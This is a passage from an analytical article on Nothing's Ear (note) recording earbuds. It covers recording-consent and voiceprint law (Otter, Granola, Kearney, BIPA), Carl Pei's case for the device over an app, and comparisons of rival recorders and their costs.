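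Much of the dispute is about whether Otter is a tool or an eavesdropper. If Maya uses a tape recorder, its manufacturer hasn't joined the conversation, but a company that keeps the conversation and uses it for its own business looks more like an outsider listening in. Lee found it plausible that Otter had kept and used conversations this way, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026).

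Some judges go further and consider what the company could do with the conversation, even if it hasn't done it. Judge Susan Illston took this approach in August 2025, in a case about an AI system that answers calls for pizza restaurants (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). Nothing's written assurance to some US customers that it doesn't normally train AI on their data would help the company if the court considers actual use. If the court considers capability, the contracts and technical controls that limit what Nothing and its suppliers could do with the recordings would matter more.

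A newer lawsuit involves Granola, software that resembles the Ear (note) more closely. It takes notes directly from the user's microphone and computer speakers, so no visible bot joins the meeting. The plaintiffs, who sued on 30 July 2026, quote Granola's website as promising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (2026). Granola offers a chat message and a video watermark as notices, but both are off by default. Granola says it doesn't save audio, but the plaintiffs object to the live transcription too.

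Barnes & Thornburg's lawyers expected the federal claim against Granola to be hard to sustain, because the user's consent is normally enough under federal law. The plaintiffs respond that Granola violated other laws and so falls under the crime-or-tort exception. The federal appeals court for California has read that exception narrowly, requiring a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. Lee let the federal claim against Otter proceed at almost the same time, so the argument clearly has some chance at an early stage. No court has yet decided the Granola case on its merits.

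Other companies have won early rulings. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a complaint that Google's Gemini assistant read private communications, because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that it accessed. Bleicher and Landis report that the plaintiffs have since amended the complaint. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in May that courts had ruled for both sides and established no bright-line rule, which is still a fair description in December.

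People can see an Ear (note) case on a table, so it gives them more notice than Granola does, but the earbuds may not give any more. If the earbuds record calls without an announcement, the person at the other end will be in much the same position as the people suing Granola.

### A call between New York and California

Suppose Maya, in New York, calls Lena in Los Angeles and records the call through the earbuds without telling her. Federal and New York law permit this because Maya is part of the call. California law does not, because Lena has not consented. Lena is probably on a mobile phone, and California's ban covers mobile calls whether or not they are confidential.

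The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Employees of a brokerage in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. The court applied California law. It reasoned that Californians would have little protection if out-of-state companies could ignore the rule, and that applying it would barely affect Georgia's interests, since a company that obeys California's rule doesn't break Georgia's.

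*Kearney* involved a business that routinely recorded its clients, and a New York court might weigh the conflict differently if Lena sued there. But Maya would be unwise to rely on that. She may not know that Lena is in California, because a mobile number doesn't reveal where its owner is.

It's safest to follow the stricter rule and tell Lena before recording. The court said in *Kearney* that a business doesn't violate section 632 if it clearly announces the recording at the start of a call, because the other person can then no longer reasonably expect not to be recorded. An automatic announcement like the one on the Ear (3a) would solve most of this problem, whichever states the callers are in, and Maya wouldn't have to remember to tell Lena herself.

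### A case left on a café table

Suppose Maya and Lena meet in a San Francisco café. Lena agrees to be recorded, and Maya puts the case on the table. Halfway through their conversation, Maya goes to the counter for more coffee and leaves the case recording. Lena calls her doctor while Maya is away.

The light on the case still looks the same, but the legal position has changed. Maya isn't part of the conversation with the doctor, so her consent no longer counts, and Lena agreed only to a recording of the meeting. If Maya forgot about the case, she probably hasn't committed a crime, because both the federal and the California provisions require intent. Lena also knew that the recorder was there, which weakens any claim that she expected privacy. If Maya left the case recording to find out what Lena would say, she was eavesdropping in the ordinary sense of the word.

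Two strangers at the next table, by contrast, have not agreed to be recorded, may not have noticed the case, and could easily end up in the recording. Californian law gives them limited protection if they are talking loudly enough for others to hear, because people in a café may reasonably expect to be overheard. In Germany too, their protection could depend on whether they should have expected outsiders to hear them. A quiet conversation in a corner deserves more protection than one the whole café can hear.

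Whether or not the recording is legal, many people would want Maya to ask first. For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno interviewed 31 people in cafés after exposing them to someone wearing mock-up recording glasses. Most reactions were indifferent or negative, and participants were interested in being asked for permission and in ways to block recording. The glasses suggested a camera, which people may mind more than a microphone. They were also visible on the wearer's face, whereas most people wouldn't guess that an earbud case could be recording them.

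Asking every table in a café for consent is hardly practical. Maya could keep the case close to her and Lena and take it with her to the counter. She could also delete any part of the audio where strangers are audible, along with its transcript.

### A colleague recognised without enrolment

In the third case, Lena works in Chicago and has never given the app a sample of her voice. After Monday's meeting, Maya types "Lena" over "Speaker 2". On Friday the app automatically puts Lena's name beside her remarks. If it did so by comparing voices, it must have kept a voiceprint from Monday without her signed consent.

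This resembles an Illinois case against the note-taking company Fireflies. According to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*, a woman named Cruz sued in December 2025, a month after joining a virtual meeting in which someone used the Fireflies assistant. Plaintiffs in the Illinois cases allege that Fireflies' speaker recognition made voiceprints of participants who never consented. Plaintiffs suing Otter make a similar claim and also allege that the company had no published policy for keeping and destroying voiceprints, according to Law360's *Pierson Walker et al v. Otter.ai, Inc* (2025).

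The legal position on Monday is less clear. To separate the speakers, the app may have computed a list of numbers for every voice before it knew any names. The Illinois act doesn't define "voiceprint", so courts have to decide whether a list that nobody has linked to a person counts as one. A judge refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's claim against Meta because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*. If that is the right test, an app that discards the numbers after each meeting would have a much better defence than one that keeps them for the next.

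Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that Meta won a different voiceprint case because the plaintiff had agreed to its use of his personal data when he signed up for an account. If Maya sued Nothing, the company might be able to rely on its terms in the same way, but it couldn't do so against Lena, who has no account.

Who is responsible could also depend on where the app stores voiceprints. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not collect or possess the fingerprint and face data that customers stored on their own devices. The earbuds' maker might make the same argument if voiceprints never left Maya's phone. But Apple's customers had chosen to enrol themselves, and the act also applies to individuals, so this design might just shift responsibility from the company to Maya.

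UK law makes a similar distinction, giving biometric data special protection when someone processes it to identify a person uniquely. That protection covers Friday's label but arguably not Monday's anonymous "Speaker 2". An employer that wanted the app to recognise staff would usually need their explicit consent, and would have to let them refuse without penalty.

The company could avoid most of these difficulties by enrolling only the owner and any colleagues who choose to enrol themselves. If Maya typed in a name for anyone else, it would apply only to that one meeting.

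### When asking first is the problem

If everyone must agree to a recording, anyone can veto it, including a manager who makes promises in private and denies them later. If a worker has to ask that manager for permission, the manager will refuse or choose different words. A secret recording may be the only evidence that anyone believes. The one-party rule protects the weaker person by letting them record without having to judge, during a confrontation, whether a legal exception applies.

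In *Phoenix House v Stockman* (2019), the UK's Employment Appeal Tribunal considered the case of an employee who had secretly recorded a meeting with the human resources department. The tribunal considered that secretly recording a meeting would generally be misconduct, except in the most pressing circumstances, so her recording could be lawful and still count against her at work. But it refused to treat every such recording as a betrayal of trust, and distinguished a manipulative employee trying to entrap an employer from a vulnerable one trying to keep a record.

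Asking for permission can also be a burden for people who record because of a disability or memory problem, since they may be asked why they need to and the answer may be medical. Someone with a brain injury may forget the details of a medical appointment before getting home, and a deaf employee may need a transcript to follow a meeting. Fisher (2026), in *The biggest disadvantages of using AI glasses*, criticises the effect of such devices on privacy but acknowledges that they benefit disabled and ageing people. In the UK, an employer's duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers can include letting them record meetings, in which case they can ask one manager rather than a roomful of colleagues.

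The main objection is that a recording differs from a memory in more than accuracy. Maya and Lena can argue as equals about what Lena promised when both rely on memory, but if Maya has a transcript, Lena has to dispute a document that may wrongly attribute someone else's words to her. The transcript can also reach people who never heard the conversation, and it can remain after Lena leaves the company. People who know this might happen may stop making tentative suggestions or admitting mistakes. The earbuds are also as useful to managers as they are to workers.

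These arguments support different rules. A memory aid or live transcript rarely has to be secret, so asking first preserves most of its value, provided that employers make it easy to ask. People gathering evidence of abuse often do need to record secretly. California has an exception that lets a participant do this to gather evidence of certain serious crimes, including extortion, bribery and violent felonies. That seems a better fit than general permission for secret recording, though it doesn't help a worker whose manager lies about a pay rise.

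Some institutions have restricted recording tools without waiting for the courts. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reported in September that several UK venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, had restricted Meta's smart glasses, and that privacy fears could slow the adoption of AI wearables. According to UC Today, the University of Washington and two Californian universities have banned the note-taker Read AI from their Zoom and Teams meetings, even though it lets any participant stop a recording, a feature Brewer had praised.

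Reuters found that some makers of AI devices are gaining ground faster with businesses than with consumers. Business use could help with consent for the Ear (note), because an employer can decide in advance which meetings staff may record, how they must ask, and what happens when someone says no, while a café can do little more than put up a sign.

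## Whether it needed to be a device

Employers can get meeting notes without an Ear (note), because phones and meeting software already record and transcribe speech. Pei nonetheless wrote that the product "couldn't have been an app", though Hall pointed out in a headline that it isn't an app "but it relies on one". Pei's claim could mean that no app could do the job, or only that people wouldn't bother to use one that did. The second claim is much easier to defend.

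### What "AI-native" could mean

The Ear (note) is Nothing's first "AI-native" product, but the company's earlier earbuds also had AI features. In April 2024 Nothing promised "industry-first" links to ChatGPT for its earbuds and phones, and Pei called them "our first steps towards change", according to AAP's *Nothing’s best audio products to date feature exciting upgrades*. The owner pinched an earbud to speak to the ChatGPT app on the phone. Thubron's *Nothing's new Ear (a) earbuds are up for pre-order, ChatGPT integration incoming* explained that this required a Nothing phone. The Ear (3a) later added transcripts of recorded calls.

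So "AI-native" has to mean more than "contains AI". One way to test the label is to consider how useful the product would be without AI. The 2024 earbuds without ChatGPT were still ordinary $149 earbuds, and few owners would have returned them. The Ear (note) would still work as earbuds and make recordings, but these would take as long to play back as they took to make. By this test, the label fits the Ear (note) better than anything Nothing has sold before, though the difference is one of degree.

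Pero (2026), in *Nothing's First AI Gadget Needs to Break the Mold*, took the term to imply more than a Bluetooth microphone connected to cloud computing. The Ear (note) partly meets that standard. Its case can reportedly record with no phone nearby, which a plain Bluetooth microphone can't do, but the AI processing happens through the app.

When Nothing raised $200 million in September 2025, Pei used the term for something much bigger, an AI-native operating system that would adapt to each owner. Nothing has not announced such a system for the Ear (note).

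### Pei's argument, step by step

Pei gave the November essay the title "Toolmakers", according to Europa Press' *Carl Pei (Nothing) defiende cerrar la brecha del contexto* (2026). Together with the post of 23 November and the Bloomberg interview, it amounts to roughly this argument:

1. AI models are already capable, but they know too little about a person's day to be as useful as they could be.
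2. The missing information is in the tools that people use and carry every day, not in a chat window.
3. A phone app can't capture it well enough.
4. People don't want to carry another gadget, so the hardware should be something they already wear.
5. They already wear earbuds.
6. New technology wins people over at work first, so the first product should be a tool for work.

Pei's argument depends mostly on his claim that the product couldn't have been a phone app. If an app could capture the same information, the points about carrying and wearing would favour the phone, which most people have with them for more of the day than their earbuds. But Pei defended the claim about apps least. Popa, Schenck and Europa Press all reported it, and none reported a reason for it.

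### Context that is already text

Only some of Pei's examples of missing context call for a microphone. Popa reported that people copy emails, calendars and threads from the chat service Slack into an AI chat box, and that they lose ideas that come up in conversation. The emails, calendars and Slack threads are already text on a server, so software can pass them to an AI model without a microphone. Popa noted that Arvind Jain, who runs Glean, had also talked in October about giving AI more context about work. Glean sells software that searches a company's documents and messages.

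That leaves conversation, which does need a microphone of some kind. But more recordings may help less than Pei expects. In the test by Porada and colleagues, voice samples and work documents helped the systems far more than records of earlier meetings did. The test was too narrow to prove Pei wrong. If Maya wants to know what the landlord promised in March, and nobody wrote it down, she still needs a recording.

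### What else could record Maya's day

Suppose Maya has four conversations about the office move in one day. She meets three colleagues in person, takes an ordinary phone call from the landlord, speaks to the removal firm on WhatsApp, and joins a Zoom meeting with the architect on her laptop. The table compares the ways she could record them.

| Method | Colleagues around a table | Landlord's phone call | WhatsApp call | Zoom meeting |
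| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone's voice recorder | Yes | No | No | From the laptop's loudspeaker |
| Phone's own call recording | No | Yes, where available | No | No |
| Meeting software | Through a laptop, as one participant | No | No | Yes, with names |
| Card-shaped recorder on the phone | Yes | Yes, if she holds the phone to her ear | Yes, if she holds the phone to her ear | From the laptop's loudspeaker |
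| Ear (note), as announced | Yes, with the case | Yes, with the earbuds | Probably, with the earbuds | Unconfirmed with the earbuds, or from the loudspeaker with the case |

A phone is a serious competitor for recording the meeting around the table. Google's Recorder app on Pixel phones and Apple's Voice Memos both make transcripts. If Maya puts her phone where the case would have been, it is just as far from everyone's mouth, and the room echo is the same. Nothing's microphones may be better than the phone's, but nobody has published a comparison.

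The case is more convenient than a phone in some ways. Maya may want her phone during the meeting to look up the floor plan, and picking it up moves the microphone and adds noise. An incoming call can also interrupt a recording app. The case avoids both problems and doesn't use the phone's battery.

A physical button is a smaller advantage than it seems. Owners of recent iPhones can set the Action button to start a voice memo, and some of Nothing's own phones have an Essential Key that records a voice note when held down. TechNode reported that Nothing is considering letting owners program the new case's Talk button for other tasks, which would make it more useful but also more like the buttons on those phones.

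Pei's claim is strongest for calls, because phones keep outside apps from recording them. Phone makers can still add recording themselves. Apple added it to the iPhone in October 2024, with a spoken announcement and a transcript, though at first not in the European Union. Some of Nothing's own phones can record calls too. Neither company's phone feature works for Maya's WhatsApp call, but earbuds can record it, which makes such calls the clearest case for hardware. They are a weaker case for the Ear (note) itself, because Nothing's $99 Ear (3a) can already record them.

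Unlike a microphone in a room, meeting software such as Zoom receives each person's sound separately, from a named account, so it can label the architect's words without recognising the architect's voice. When two people talk at once, their voices arrive on separate streams. That removes much of the difficulty that made the office-meeting transcripts so poor. But if four colleagues share one laptop, Zoom treats them as a single participant, and their voices arrive mixed together under one name. Zoom also doesn't capture what people agree in the corridor after the meeting.

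Separate recorders can also handle calls. Plaud, the best-known maker, sells a card-shaped recorder called the Note that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. During a call, it picks up the vibrations that the earpiece sends through the phone's body. This works with any calling app, but not if Maya takes the call through earbuds, because the earpiece is then silent.

Each part of the Ear (note) therefore has a substitute, but the product combines them. According to TechNode, it both records a room and captures calls through a headset, jobs that people often give to separate devices or apps. A buyer who regularly does both might well prefer one product and one archive, while someone who does only one has less reason to buy it.

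Androidworld's report could further weaken Pei's claim. It describes Nothing's Essential app as a way to organise conversations that people record with their smartphone or earbuds. If the app accepts recordings from any phone, Maya could have her summaries, task list and search without buying the case, and most of the product could have been an app. But Gangwar describes the app as built specifically for the new device, and the company has not said which description is right.

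### Something people already wear

Pei's answer to earlier AI gadgets is to avoid adding a new gadget. In the 23 November post, he wrote that Nothing "took something you already wear and trust" and made it intelligent. Ubergizmo reported a similar point from the interview, that people shouldn't have to learn to use an unfamiliar device.

The usual cautionary example is the Humane AI Pin, a $699 badge with a camera, a microphone and a small projector, which also needed a $24 monthly subscription. Humane sold most of its assets to the computer maker HP for $116 million in February 2025, and the pins stopped working as AI assistants within days. Earbuds are a safer purchase because the Ear (note) should still play music and carry calls if Nothing closed the servers behind the Essential app.

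The Ear (note) saves people from carrying an extra gadget only if they need new earbuds anyway and would have been happy with Nothing's. Someone who already owns Apple's AirPods and likes them has to replace them or carry two cases.

Other wearables can also record. According to Ubergizmo, Pei compared the Ear (note) with the recording mode on the Apple Watch Series 12 and with Bee, Amazon's wearable recorder. A watch stays on the wrist all day, while earbuds spend much of the day in their case, and Nothing expects them to be there during a meeting.

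### Ears instead of glasses

Loeffler (2026) makes the fullest case for earbuds in *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face*, arguing that companies added AI to smart glasses because their existing glasses weren't selling well, and that the cameras doomed the idea. Most owners want to film a bike ride or translate a conversation abroad, but a small minority have used the glasses to harass women or film bullying, and people are now suspicious of everyone who wears a pair. Bars, clubs and courts have banned the glasses.

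In this account, people no longer notice earbuds, which is the hardest thing for consumer hardware to achieve. Maruchi Kim, who worked on Google's extended-reality team until earlier in 2026, told Loeffler that earbuds began as technology and aren't meant to be a fashion accessory, unlike glasses, pendants and pins. They also suit conversation with an AI assistant, because only the wearer hears the replies.

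This is a good argument for the TALK button and the AI agents that Nothing promises, but a much weaker one for the RECORD button. Loeffler says glasses failed because people don't like being recorded without their consent, and the Ear (note) is a device for recording people. Irtaza Shahid, a researcher at the audio AI company Hearvana, told Loeffler that glasses create an "unusual privacy asymmetry", because the wearer knows about the sensor and the people nearby may not. Shahid was talking about cameras, but a microphone in an earbud case creates the same asymmetry, which grows as people notice earbuds less.

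Nobody wears the earbuds in the office-move meeting. The company could have sold the same recorder without them, and Plaud built its business on standalone recorders.

The company may not be fully persuaded by the case against glasses. Pei's essay listed glasses, the pendant and the pin among the magical consumer devices that the industry is chasing. Yet Popa mentioned an October report that Nothing plans two pairs of AI glasses.

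### Offices before homes

Pei uses history to support the claim about work. According to Popa's account of the essay, computers spread as spreadsheet machines and mobile phones as car phones for dealmakers. Europa Press reports that Pei traced the iPhone back thirty years to the pagers on doctors' belts. On this view, AI is near the start of a similar progression, and the device that changes everyone's life will come at the end.

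Pei's examples are fair, but he chose them, and the iPhone spread in the opposite direction, from consumers to offices. Apple sold it to consumers in 2007, when offices preferred the BlackBerry, and only added proper support for corporate email the following year. Employees who had bought one for themselves then took it to work. Wireless earbuds are an even closer counterexample, because they spread mainly among people who wanted to listen to music without a cable.

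Pei also pointed out that coding makes up more than half of what companies spend on AI for specific jobs. That is decent evidence that businesses pay for AI early, but not that they need new hardware for it, because programmers use AI on the computers they already have, and the code it needs to read is already text.

Starting with work still makes some sense, because people at work have a reason to want a list of tasks, and someone else may pay. Before the preview, Mehrotra (2026), in *Nothing’s first AI gadget arrives in December*, hoped the product wouldn't be another Humane pin and thought an office tool might be the smarter choice. Reuters' finding that AI devices were gaining ground faster with businesses than with consumers also supports Pei.

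An employer buying the earbuds for staff, though, would want to control who can record, where the files go and what happens to those files when someone leaves. None of the six features that Nothing has announced for the app and device gives an employer that control. They are for an individual like Maya, who buys the earbuds herself and takes them to work, much as people did with iPhones.

### The rivals, and what two years could cost

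Nothing's all-in-one design isn't unique, although AndroidGuys presented it as what distinguishes the earbuds from the standalone AI recorders that had "flooded the market". Keverenge pointed out that Plaud already had AI earbuds with a recording case, the Plaud One. Other earbuds that can record through the case or the buds include Anker's Soundcore Liberty 5 Pro Max, Viaim's RecDot and Mobvoi's TicNote Pods. Support for AI agents doesn't clearly set Nothing apart either. Pero noted that devices like Plaud's have started to carry out spoken requests, such as creating a document or drafting an email.

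The look of its products may be what sets Nothing apart. Pei argued in the essay that work tools should be as attractive as consumer ones and gave the example of the Valentine, a bright red portable typewriter that Olivetti introduced in 1969. The Valentine was an odd choice for a company about to sell a tool, because although it became a design classic and entered museum collections, it was expensive for what it did and sold poorly.

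The price on the box may be the smaller part of the cost, because many makers of AI recorders charge for transcription. Plaud's card-shaped Note shows how this adds up. In late 2025 it cost $159 in the United States and came with 300 free minutes of transcription a month. For $99.99 a year, the owner got 1,200 minutes a month instead. Over two years:

$159 + 2 × $99.99 = $358.98

The subscription costs more than the recorder. An unlimited plan at $239.99 a year would have brought the total to $638.98. Whether Maya needs a subscription depends on how much she records. A one-hour meeting every week takes about 260 minutes a month, which fits into the free allowance, but two such meetings a week would exceed it.

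Makers charge this way partly because transcription on a server costs them money for as long as the customer uses the product. In 2025 OpenAI's list price for developers using Whisper was 0.6 cents per minute. For an owner who records 1,200 minutes a month, that comes to:

1,200 × $0.006 × 24 months = $172.80

This is more than the $149 that Nothing charges for its most expensive current earbuds. The estimate is high for a typical customer, since most people record much less, cheaper transcription models exist, and transcribing on the owner's phone would cost the company very little. But it leaves out the cost of summaries and search. Even so, it shows why a company might hesitate to promise unlimited transcription for a single payment.

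Nothing has neither announced a subscription nor ruled one out. The only hint of one is AndroidGuys' interpretation of comments by Pei, which the site didn't quote. A fee of $10 a month would add $240 over two years, bringing the total to $389 even if the Ear (note) cost no more than Nothing's $149 earbuds.

A $99 pair of Ear (3a) earbuds records calls, and the buyer's phone can record meetings. With that setup, the calls and meetings wouldn't be in a single archive, and Maya would have to leave her phone on the table. It is hard to judge whether avoiding those drawbacks is worth the extra money until Nothing publishes the price of the Ear (note).

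### What the sceptics said

In an article published on 12 November, before Nothing had revealed the product, Pero asked whether the world really needs another Bluetooth microphone. Pero found such gadgets useful at times but "a little deflating", since people already own microphones in their phones and earbuds. Pero has praised other single-purpose gadgets that do things a phone can do, such as handheld games consoles and imitation iPods. But Pero thought putting AI in separate hardware was often superficial, because most AI has to run in the cloud or on a more powerful device such as a phone.

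The preview resolved part of this. The company did use earbuds, one of Pero's two examples of gadgets that already have microphones, and the case can reportedly record by itself. The point about where the AI runs still applies.

Schenck thought Pei's remark about apps sounded "almost proactively defensive", as if it answered a criticism nobody had yet made. It reminded Schenck of the Rabbit R1, an AI gadget that cost $199 in 2024. (Schenck attributed the R1 to Humane, but it was made by a separate company, Rabbit.) Soon after its release, Android Authority got the R1's software running on an ordinary Android phone, and critics asked why anyone should pay for the device. That criticism would be harder to make of the Ear (note) for calls, because a phone app can't record a WhatsApp call, but it could apply to recording meetings. Schenck also thought that recorders and note-takers had been "done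 to death".

Diaz (2026) gave the bluntest verdict the day after the preview, writing "I'll pass" in *The Ear Note is Nothing's AI device with a recording case*. Diaz, who writes for Android Central, hadn't used the product and was reacting to the idea, so the verdict is little evidence of how well it works. Keverenge was more neutral and considered privacy a bigger question than whether Nothing was first.

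These opinions come from professional gadget reviewers who already own several microphones. They are good judges of whether a product is new, but may be worse at judging whether a lawyer or an estate agent who spends the day on calls would pay to stop taking notes.

### How many people want one

According to Keverenge, Pei sees AI gadgets as niche products for now. The essay rejected the hunt for an "iPhone moment", and Schenck took it to mean that the era's defining device is probably still years away. Chief executives rarely play down a whole category a few weeks before entering it, but doing so makes disappointing sales easier to explain.

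The available sales figures are consistent with a niche market. The Verge reported from internal data that Humane had shipped only about 10,000 pins by August 2024, and that for part of that summer customers returned more pins than they bought. Recorders have sold far better. Plaud said in 2025 that it had sold more than a million devices since 2023, though this is the company's own figure and doesn't show how many are still in use. Even so, it suggests that many people will carry another gadget if it does one job they need.

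It also shows why Nothing would still prefer to sell earbuds. The research firm Canalys estimated that companies shipped about 78 million pairs of wireless earbuds in the first three months of 2025. If one buyer in a hundred wanted a recorder in the case, that would be about 780,000 pairs in a quarter, nearly as many devices as Plaud had sold in about two years. Nothing would win only a fraction of those buyers, and Plaud, Anker and others are competing for them too.
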